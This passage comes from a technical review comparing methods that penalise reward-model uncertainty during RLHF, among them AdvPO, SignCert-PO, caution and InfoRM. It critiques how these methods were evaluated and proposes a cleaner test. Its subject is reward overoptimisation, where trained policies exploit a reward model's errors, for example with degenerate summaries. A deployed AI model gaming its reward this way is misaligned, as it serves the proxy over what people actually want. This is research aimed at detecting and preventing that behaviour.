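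The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that freeze the backbone did much better with Skywork models than with generic ones. On generic models, they fell behind the adapters and dropout, which can adapt the features to the task.

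This pattern fits the theory. A linear head can only use what the embedding already contains, and a network trained on millions of preferences is more likely to represent quality in a roughly linear way. The good results for the elliptical width therefore come mainly from settings where someone else had already trained the features on a large preference dataset. Most policy-training experiments fine-tune the whole reward model instead of freezing it.

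Calibration differed little between methods. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance that a response wins and how often it wins. For the 0.6-billion and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on UltraFeedback, this error was below 0.1 for all four methods. The corresponding error for the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01. Across all settings, the bound error usually stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads at 32 billion parameters. Larger models gained less in ranking score than in accuracy, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

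A good ranking score does not require informative widths. Suppose half of the test pairs have a predicted gap of 0.5, the other half have a gap of 3, and the Bradley-Terry probabilities are correct. Without intervals, the score would be 0.37. Giving every response the same margin of 0.5 means only the larger-gap pairs count as confident, which raises the score to 0.51. But subtracting that constant margin from every reward would not change a policy's training. To isolate what the widths contribute, the benchmark would need to compare each method with a constant margin tuned in the same way.

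The researchers left out policy training to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of reinforcement learning. They argue that finding good estimates in isolation is a more reliable foundation than expensive full training runs. This is reasonable as a first screen, since a measure that fails on fixed pairs is unlikely to do better on a policy's responses. However, a policy's responses are selected to exploit the reward model under test, unlike the pairs in RewardBench.

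### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

Average uncertainty can fall during training. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to output a mean and a standard deviation for each response. The researchers measured a response's uncertainty by how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, and subtracted a multiple of that uncertainty from the reward during PPO. Uncertainty rose and then declined over the run, and it dropped sharply between steps 200 and 300, when the reward was climbing fast. The penalty delayed overoptimisation, but true reward, as measured by a second reward model trained on held-out data, still began to fall around step 3,000.

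The decline is hard to interpret because the policy was rewarded for reducing its uncertainty. The measure also depends on the predicted reward. For two distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 if their means are equal but 0.14 if they differ by 4. A response with a predicted reward far above all the others therefore counts as certain, even if that prediction is wrong. Sun and colleagues found uncertainty 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on familiar chat data. Their measure can evidently detect a change of subject or language, but the experiment did not test whether the reward model overrated the unfamiliar responses.

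Yu and colleagues come closer to the necessary comparison. For individual school mathematics problems, they plotted each sampled response's reward against its unfamiliarity score and marked the correct answers. The score is the prediction error used in caution, which is related to the elliptical width but not the same. For one problem, a long, wrong answer ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. For another, a correct answer rose from 976th to first.

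These examples support a link between unfamiliarity and error among responses to the same prompt, but answer format may explain much of it. The wrong answer ignored the instruction to put the final number after a special marker, while most of the familiar responses followed it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on these easier problems the penalty mostly filters out badly formatted answers, many of which contain the right number. They don't report a correlation across problems, and the policy never changes because the method only selects among its samples.

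The network was trained only on school mathematics, and results on harder problems are mixed. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the response selected from 512 candidates.

| Selection rule | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Highest reward minus penalty | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Most familiar | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on both, so unfamiliar responses probably were wrong more often. But ignoring the reward helped more, so the penalty did not make the reward model's scores useful again. Detection also depended heavily on the features, and novelty alone was a poor guide to error. When the network predicted a random network's outputs instead of the reward model's features, accuracy on school mathematics with 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81% for the original method.

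In an illustration with eight responses, Ono and colleagues checked their reliability measure, the distance the weights must move to reverse an advantage, against the true reward. The two responses whose advantages had the wrong sign had the smallest distances. This within-prompt comparison favours their measure, because a small advantage is easily given the wrong sign and also makes the distance small. A response that the reward model greatly overrates has a large advantage, so it counts as reliable unless its embedding is also far from the group's average. Their rank correlations, described earlier, concern robustness to noise, not reward errors.

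Calibrated intervals can also fail as the policy drifts. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward, then uses conformal prediction, which adjusts the intervals on held-out data until they reach a chosen coverage. Its training method treats the interval's width as the amount of noise in each reward. The coverage guarantee normally requires new responses to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, but that distribution shifts as the policy trains. Even without drift, 90% coverage is an average over all responses. The intervals can miss the true reward of every response in a group that makes up 10% of the data, and the policy could learn to exploit that group.

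If a reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, even the best fit to unlimited comparisons from the starting policy can be wrong for later policies. This can happen however narrow the width has become, as in the earlier answer-length example. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation to this limitation combined with a shift in the distribution of responses. Ensembles can miss errors in a similar way. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies exploited misleading features on which all the members agreed.

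### A decisive test

The most informative experiment would measure the rank correlation between width and signed error within prompts, at several fixed KL divergences from the starting policy. Researchers could train a policy without a width penalty and save it before, at and after the peak in gold reward. They would need to leave the penalty out at first because it teaches the policy to avoid responses with wide bounds. They would then sample, say, 64 responses to each of 500 prompts from each saved policy and compute the gold reward, proxy reward and width of every response.

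The analysis has to compare responses to the same prompt, because preference data don't determine each prompt's overall reward level and only the reward differences between such responses have a meaningful error. Comparing responses at the same checkpoint also removes the time trend.

The two reward models also need a common scale. If researchers flip 30% of the labels, a true reward gap of 2 produces the same win rate as a gap of 0.63 would with clean labels. A proxy that fits those labels perfectly will therefore appear to score every good response too low. Researchers could estimate the scale on responses from the starting policy and keep it fixed afterwards.

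The analysis should then control for the predicted reward, because the signed error is the predicted reward minus the true reward. If the predicted reward equals the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, its correlation with the error is 0.71. A width equal to the predicted reward would have the same correlation, but subtracting half that width from each score would not change any ranking. Comparing responses with nearly equal predicted rewards would remove this effect.

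The test should also control for length, because reward models often overrate long answers, and long answers may have unusual embeddings. If the correlation between width and reward error disappeared among responses of similar length, a length penalty would work as well. Other simple baselines are the norm of the embedding and the probability of the response under the starting policy. Including widths from both individual embeddings and embedding differences, with and without a reference response, would also show which version of the matrix works best.

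The rank correlation for one prompt with 64 responses has a standard error of about 0.13, and averaging over 500 prompts reduces this to about 0.006. But all the errors come from one set of fitted weights, so the prompts are not independent tests of the method. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several reward models trained on different samples of comparisons. Testing each saved policy requires 32,000 responses. With Zhang and colleagues' batch size of 64, 1,500 PPO steps generate 96,000, three times as many, so the test takes little compute compared with the training runs.

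If width and reward error stayed positively correlated after gold reward peaked, that would be strong evidence for the penalty. The slope of error against width, at a fixed predicted reward, would also suggest a value for the penalty coefficient. If the correlation were near zero, any benefit of the penalty would have to come from slowing the policy down. A negative correlation would mean that the penalty favours overrated responses. Checking how many of the most overrated tenth of responses are among the widest tenth would also be useful, because training pushes the policy toward extremes that an average correlation can hide.

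If widths track reward errors under ordinary PPO, researchers should repeat the measurement on a policy trained with the width penalty. The penalty makes width part of the objective, so training favours responses with overestimated rewards and narrow bounds, which could weaken the correlation.

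## Elliptical penalties in language-model training

Researchers have used width penalties, and similar ones, to train policies and to choose among sampled responses. The penalised versions usually did better than the unpenalised ones, but most of these experiments changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the ellipsoid contributed.

### AdvPO's objective and training loop

AdvPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a policy against a worst case that all its responses share. It looks for the policy π with the highest value of

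min over w of {E[wᵀh(x, y)] − E[wᵀh(x, y_ref)]} − β KL(π‖π₀).

Here y is the policy's response to prompt x, y_ref is a reference response, and w ranges over the ellipsoid √((w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ)) ≤ b. The matrix M is the sum of the outer products of individual training embeddings. In the experiments, the reference responses were the ones labellers had preferred in the dataset, but responses from the starting policy would also work.

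With g as the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the references, the worst weights take the form derived earlier:

w_adv = ŵ − b M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

Training then proceeds as follows.

1. Run the reward model's training responses through the finished network once and compute M⁻¹.
2. Let the policy respond to a batch of prompts, and estimate g.
3. Compute w_adv and score each response with it instead of ŵ.
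4. Update the policy with PPO on these scores, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 2.

The weights w_adv depend on the policy, but PPO can treat them as constant within an update because they minimise the objective over the ellipsoid, so a small shift in them has no first-order effect on the worst-case reward. AdvPO therefore changes only the reward and can use an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

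Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO in their synthetic set-up, with no KL penalty. The gold reward rose and then declined under PPO, but it stayed high under AdvPO, and the AdvPO policy remained close to its starting point. This is evidence that AdvPO's penalty prevents overoptimisation. But a KL penalty or early stopping would also have kept the policy close to its starting point, and the PPO run used neither.

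### Results with human preference data

In the second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human labels and used a KL coefficient of 0.05. To compare two policies, they showed GPT-4 each pair of responses once in each order. If GPT-4 contradicted itself or declared a tie, three people judged the pair and the majority decided. The test used 200 prompts from the Anthropic HH dialogues and 100 Reddit posts from the TL;DR summarisation set.

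The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. We calculated the 95% intervals from the reported win and loss rates. They include only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, not the variation between training runs.

| Comparison | Anthropic HH | 95% interval | TL;DR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response width penalty against PPO | 6.5 | −4 to 17 | 20 | 3 to 37 |
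| AdvPO against PPO | 11 | 1 to 21 | 57 | 42 to 72 |
| AdvPO against PPO with references | 10.5 | −0.2 to 21 | 16 | −3 to 35 |
| AdvPO against per-response width penalty | 11.5 | 1 to 22 | 37 | 19 to 55 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 6 | −5 to 17 | 57 | 42 to 72 |
| AdvPO against an ensemble penalty | 12.5 | 1 to 24 | 57 | 41 to 73 |

AdvPO won every comparison, and its 57-point lead over PPO on TL;DR is far too large to be explained by which prompts happened to be in the test set. But PPO closed most of that gap when it used the same references, and the remaining 16 points could be due to chance.

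The improvement in PPO is surprising because, with fixed reward weights, the references' average reward does not depend on the policy, so subtracting it leaves the best policy unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs. Subtracting a reference's reward for each prompt could still make the updates less noisy by removing differences in reward level between prompts. Part of AdvPO's lead over plain PPO may therefore come from easier optimisation.

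Because AdvPO's penalty depends on g, the references also pull the policy's average embedding towards that of the responses people preferred, an effect they cannot have in PPO. On TL;DR, the references were good summaries, and removing them lowered AdvPO's result by 57 points. On the dialogues, where Zhang and colleagues describe the references as noisy, removing them lowered it by only 6. A pull towards good examples might help even if the matrix M contained no useful information about uncertainty. Replacing M with the identity matrix would have tested this, but the experiments did not include such a run.

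The per-response penalty gives a cleaner estimate of what the width adds to PPO. It beat PPO by 20 points on TL;DR and by 6.5 on the dialogues, where the interval includes zero. The results provide no evidence that sharing the worst case across responses is better in itself, since AdvPO's lead over the per-response penalty combines the effects of sharing and references. On TL;DR, AdvPO beat its own version without references by more than it beat the per-response penalty, which suggests that sharing without references was no improvement. This evidence is indirect, however, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare that version with the per-response penalty.

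The comparison with ensembles changes the reward as well as the uncertainty estimate. The ensemble had three 3-billion-parameter models, and the policy maximised their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. AdvPO used the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model, which are probably more accurate. The comparison is fair for methods with a similar memory budget, but it doesn't establish that the width measures uncertainty better than disagreement does.

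### SignCert-PO

Two years later, Ono and colleagues compared AdvPO with their own method, SignCert-PO, which needs no data from the reward model's training. SignCert-PO builds on Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO. If Aⱼ, a response's advantage over its group's average, has the wrong sign, training makes a bad response more likely or a good one less likely.

For each response, SignCert-PO imagines an adversary who can move the weights of the head by a distance of up to ε, in whatever direction most weakens that response's advantage. The result is

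Ãⱼ = Aⱼ × (1 − ε‖hⱼ − h̄‖/|Aⱼ|),

where h̄ is the group's average embedding. In other words, the size of the advantage shrinks by ε times the distance of the response from the group's average. This distance takes the place of the elliptical width, because a Euclidean ball of radius ε replaces the ellipsoid. The ball treats all directions alike, however much or little data they have.

The algorithm sets ε separately for each batch. For every response, it computes |Aⱼ|/‖hⱼ − h̄‖, the distance the weights must move to reverse the sign of the advantage. It then picks ε so that this distance is less than ε for a chosen fraction q of responses, and the advantages of those responses change sign. At q = 0.4, the best setting for one of the models, training pushes 40% of responses in the opposite direction from the one the reward model indicates.

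SignCert-PO shrinks advantages toward zero, whereas the usual pessimistic penalty lowers them all. Suppose that two responses both lie 2 units from the group's average, that their advantages are 1 and −1, and that ε is 0.3. SignCert-PO changes the advantages to 0.4 and −0.4. A pessimistic penalty of the same size would change them to 0.4 and −1.6, before any recentring. SignCert-PO thus allows that an unusual response with a low score may be underrated, while a pessimistic penalty lowers its advantage further because it is unusual.

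Ono and colleagues object that a shared adversary like AdvPO's penalises a response with a reliable score as much as one with an unreliable score. This overstates the problem, because a shared penalty still varies with how far each response lies along the adversary's direction. However, the penalty does not account for the size of a response's own advantage.

### AdvPO in the 2026 comparison

The experiments used gold models to label the preference data and judge the results. Ono and colleagues found no public code for AdvPO, so they implemented it from the paper and tried the original four values of b². In describing this baseline, they do not mention reference responses, which had made a large difference in the original TL;DR results.

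The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. Most entries are averages over three training runs, but those marked with an asterisk come from a single run.

| Task and model | Starting policy | Dr.GRPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
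| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1* | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0* | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

AdvPO's largest gain was with Pythia 1B, where Dr.GRPO overoptimised badly, reaching a win rate of 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%. AdvPO ended at 47.0%, so it prevented much of the fall, but stopping Dr.GRPO at its best point would have worked better. A developer without a gold model could not identify that point exactly, but Ono and colleagues also used the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts to choose every method's settings, including AdvPO's multiplier.

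With Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, AdvPO reduced the win rate from 66.9% to 58.1%, probably because this reward model was still fairly reliable. Without a penalty, it agreed with the gold model on 66% of pairs of responses from the policy in training, compared with 53% for Pythia 1B. SignCert-PO did not help either, and its win rate fell steadily from 66.0% at q = 0.1 to 53.6% at q = 0.5. A penalty does some harm when the reward model is right. Tuning could not switch the penalty off because the options for b² did not include zero, and even the smallest value tested may have been too large here.

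The size of the gains also depends on the judge. The gold model that judged the Pythia 1B policies had also labelled the preference data, so the researchers also used Gemma 3 27B, which is unrelated to the other models, to judge them. The ranking stayed the same, but AdvPO's lead over Dr.GRPO fell from 26 points to 12. AdvPO's penalty also did not keep the policy from producing degenerate text. In one published example, its summary of a Reddit post is a string of fragments separated by slashes that repeats "worried about outcome".

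Other remedies worked at least as well for Pythia 1B. Dr.GRPO reached 57.6% in a single run when the researchers retrained the reward model on the policy's new responses. With about 580,000 comparisons instead of 116,000, Dr.GRPO without a penalty reached 63.3%, higher than any penalised policy trained on the smaller set. Unlike these remedies, a penalty needs no new labels.

AdvPO was also slower. A training step with Pythia 1B took 7.5 seconds with either Dr.GRPO or SignCert-PO and 10.9 seconds with AdvPO. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, a step took 10.7 seconds with Dr.GRPO, 10.8 with SignCert-PO and 16.3 with AdvPO. Computing the width takes too little time to explain this increase of roughly half, so the extra time probably comes from the rest of the procedure or from the implementation.

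### What the distance adds to SignCert-PO

Ono and colleagues also ran SignCert-PO without the distance ‖hⱼ − h̄‖. In this version, every advantage in a batch shrinks by the same amount, and small advantages change sign. The method then uses information from the embeddings only through the rewards.

With Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO without the distance, which measures how unusual a response is, reached a win rate of 54.3%, compared with 60.0% for full SignCert-PO and 21.0% for Dr.GRPO. This version therefore kept about 85% of SignCert-PO's gain over Dr.GRPO. The distance added 5.7 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 11 points based on three runs of each version. The version without the distance also beat the reimplemented AdvPO by 7 points.

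This result weakens the case for the geometry in general. When a reward model is unreliable, most of the benefit may come from discounting small differences in predicted reward, which requires neither a covariance matrix nor the training data. An ellipsoid could still contribute more than a Euclidean ball, because it accounts for where the data are scarce.

In the real experiment, the distance varied too little between responses to affect their weights much. It would matter more if the responses that exploit the reward model were clear outliers in embedding space, as they are in the artificial illustration by Ono and colleagues.

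SignCert-PO's win rate also depended heavily on q. With Pythia 1B, it was 20% at q = 0.1, 43% at 0.25 and 60% at 0.4. At 0.25, the resulting policy was slightly worse than AdvPO's. SignCert-PO also still needed a large enough KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed when the KL coefficient was only 0.001.

### Choosing among sampled responses

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler test of a penalty because the policy stays fixed. Liu, Lu and Sun selected the answer with the highest lower confidence bound. Their elliptical bound uses frozen embeddings from OPT-1.3B, a pretrained language model, and a weighted matrix of embedding differences. The candidates and the fitted reward were the same with and without the penalty, so any difference in the result comes from the penalty.

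The effect on the gold model's score was small, at most 2.2% for plain best-of-n sampling. Liu, Lu and Sun also added the margin to three other selection rules. Across the four rules, each tested with five numbers of candidates, the pessimistic version won 17 of 20 comparisons. These comparisons used overlapping sets of answers and had no error bars, so the 17 wins are weaker evidence than they appear.

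Another of the rules penalises an answer's Wasserstein distance from the model's other answers, which for a single answer is its average distance from them. With 128 candidates, this rule raised the gold score from 244 to 342, while the elliptical margin raised it only to 250. Choosing a typical answer therefore helped far more than choosing one whose reward the comparisons had determined well.

The published examples suggest why the margin had so little effect. In one, two film reviews have nearly equal rewards, and the margin of error on the difference is 1.161. In the other, one of two cocktail recipes ends with unrelated messages about a custom order, and the margin is 1.162. If margins are almost the same for such different answers, subtracting them will rarely change which answer ranks first.

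The method's design makes this pattern likely, although two examples do not establish it. The method measures each width from zero instead of from a reference response, so the width includes uncertainty about whatever all embeddings have in common. Suppose this common part adds 100 to the squared width of two responses, and the part specific to each adds 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The widths are then 10.05 and 10.20, although the second response's specific part is twice as uncertain. Measuring from a reference response would reveal this difference.

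### Caution uses prediction error

The penalty that Yu and colleagues call caution is not elliptical. It is a multiple of a small network's squared prediction error,

‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where T is a hidden state of the reward model and P is the network's prediction of it. The method needs no covariance matrix and no preference labels. The network trains on the policy's own responses, so the penalty measures how unusual a response is for the policy, not how well comparisons have determined its reward.

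In a linear version, the prediction error is closely related to the ellipsoid. If T is a random linear function of the embedding and ridge regression fits P to T, the expected squared error at h is proportional to λ²hᵀΛ⁻²h, where Λ is computed from individual embeddings. Along an axis where the amount of data is m, each unit of squared length contributes λ²/(m + λ)² to the error, compared with λ/(m + λ) for λ times the squared width. With λ = 1 and m = 100, these contributions are about 0.0001 and 0.01. Both penalties are large where there are no data, but the prediction error shrinks faster as data accumulate.

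The real networks are nonlinear, and more accurate predictors did not produce a better penalty. The most accurate predictors had about half the error of the lightweight ones but gave a final accuracy of 78% to 80% on school mathematics, compared with 81% to 82% for the lightweight ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that a powerful predictor also learns to reproduce the features of unusual responses, which hides their novelty. The elliptical width doesn't have this problem, although it depends on the choice of λ.

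Caution limited the decline at large numbers of candidates and raised peak accuracy on these problems from 79.3% to 82.6%. These results support penalising unfamiliar responses in general, but the main comparisons do not include an elliptical penalty.

### The information-bottleneck penalty

Miao and colleagues change the reward model as well as the penalty. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a latent vector and is trained to keep information about the preference labels while discarding other information about the text. During reinforcement learning, a penalty called IBL discourages responses whose latent vectors are far, in Mahalanobis distance, from those of the starting policy's responses.

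In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues observed that responses exploiting the reward model appeared as outliers in the latent space, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed close to the starting distribution. This observation motivates the penalty. They also used the distance to detect drift. If the latent vectors are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so a program can set a threshold that flags, say, about 1% of the starting policy's responses. A higher share among the trained policy's responses indicates drift. The method would also count an unusual but excellent response as an outlier.

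Miao and colleagues state that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the latent space. Three conditions would have to hold for this equivalence to extend to the comparison-based pessimism that Zhu and colleagues analysed.

- The true reward must be linear in the latent vector, and the vector must not depend on noise in the labels. InfoRM learns its latent space from those labels.
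- The covariance S of the starting policy's latent vectors must be proportional to the matrix Λ of comparison data.
- The penalty coefficient must shrink as comparisons accumulate, because the Mahalanobis distance does not.

The second condition is hard to meet because S includes differences between prompts, which comparisons of responses to the same prompt do not measure. Suppose one latent direction mostly reflects topic, with variance 9 between prompts and 1 between responses to the same prompt, and another reflects correctness, with variance 0 between prompts and 1 between responses. Then S = diag(10, 1), while 1,000 comparisons of independently sampled responses give Λ of about diag(2000, 2000). A response 3 units from the average along either direction has a width of 0.067. Its Mahalanobis distance is 0.95 along the topic direction and 3 along the correctness direction, so the penalties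 would differ greatly even though the rewards are equally uncertain.

### Designs and controls

The table compares the designs. For the two methods in the 2026 comparison, the ranges are differences in win rate from Dr.GRPO across the six settings.

| Method | Features | Matrix | Coefficient | Aggregation | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response width penalty | last layer of the trained reward model | individual embeddings | tuned | each response | GPT-4 and people | 6.5 and 20 points ahead of PPO |
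| AdvPO, original | same | individual embeddings | tuned on proxy reward and stable widths | policy average, relative to references | GPT-4 and people | 11 and 57 points ahead of PPO |
| AdvPO, reimplemented | same | individual embeddings | tuned on gold win rate | policy average | gold model | −8.8 to +26.0 points |
| SignCert-PO | same | identity | batch quantile, tuned on gold win rate | each response, relative to its group | gold model | −0.9 to +39.0 points |
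| Pessimistic best-of-n | frozen language model | weighted differences | normal quantile | each response | gold model | gold score up 0.7% to 2.2% |
| Caution | hidden state of the reward model | none | tuned | each response | correct answer | 71.5% to 81.1% on school mathematics |
| IBL | compressed latent vector | covariance of the starting policy's responses | tunable with the outlier alarm | each response | GPT-4 | higher win rate than InfoRM alone |

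Pessimistic best-of-n sampling gives the cleanest test of adding an elliptical margin, because nothing else changes. Comparing the per-response penalty against PPO is nearly as clean, but the penalty adds a setting to tune. Neither comparison tests the shape of the ellipsoid, because neither includes a constant margin or a Euclidean distance as an alternative. Comparing AdvPO against PPO with references still mixes the effect of the width with that of the pull towards preferred responses. Comparing AdvPO against SignCert-PO changes the matrix, the adversary and the treatment of low-scoring responses together.

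Ono and colleagues describe a version of SignCert-PO that replaces the ball with an ellipsoid based on the Hessian of the comparison loss. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, so this version would isolate the effect of the shape. They did not run it, although they had trained the reward models themselves and so had the comparisons needed to compute the Hessian.
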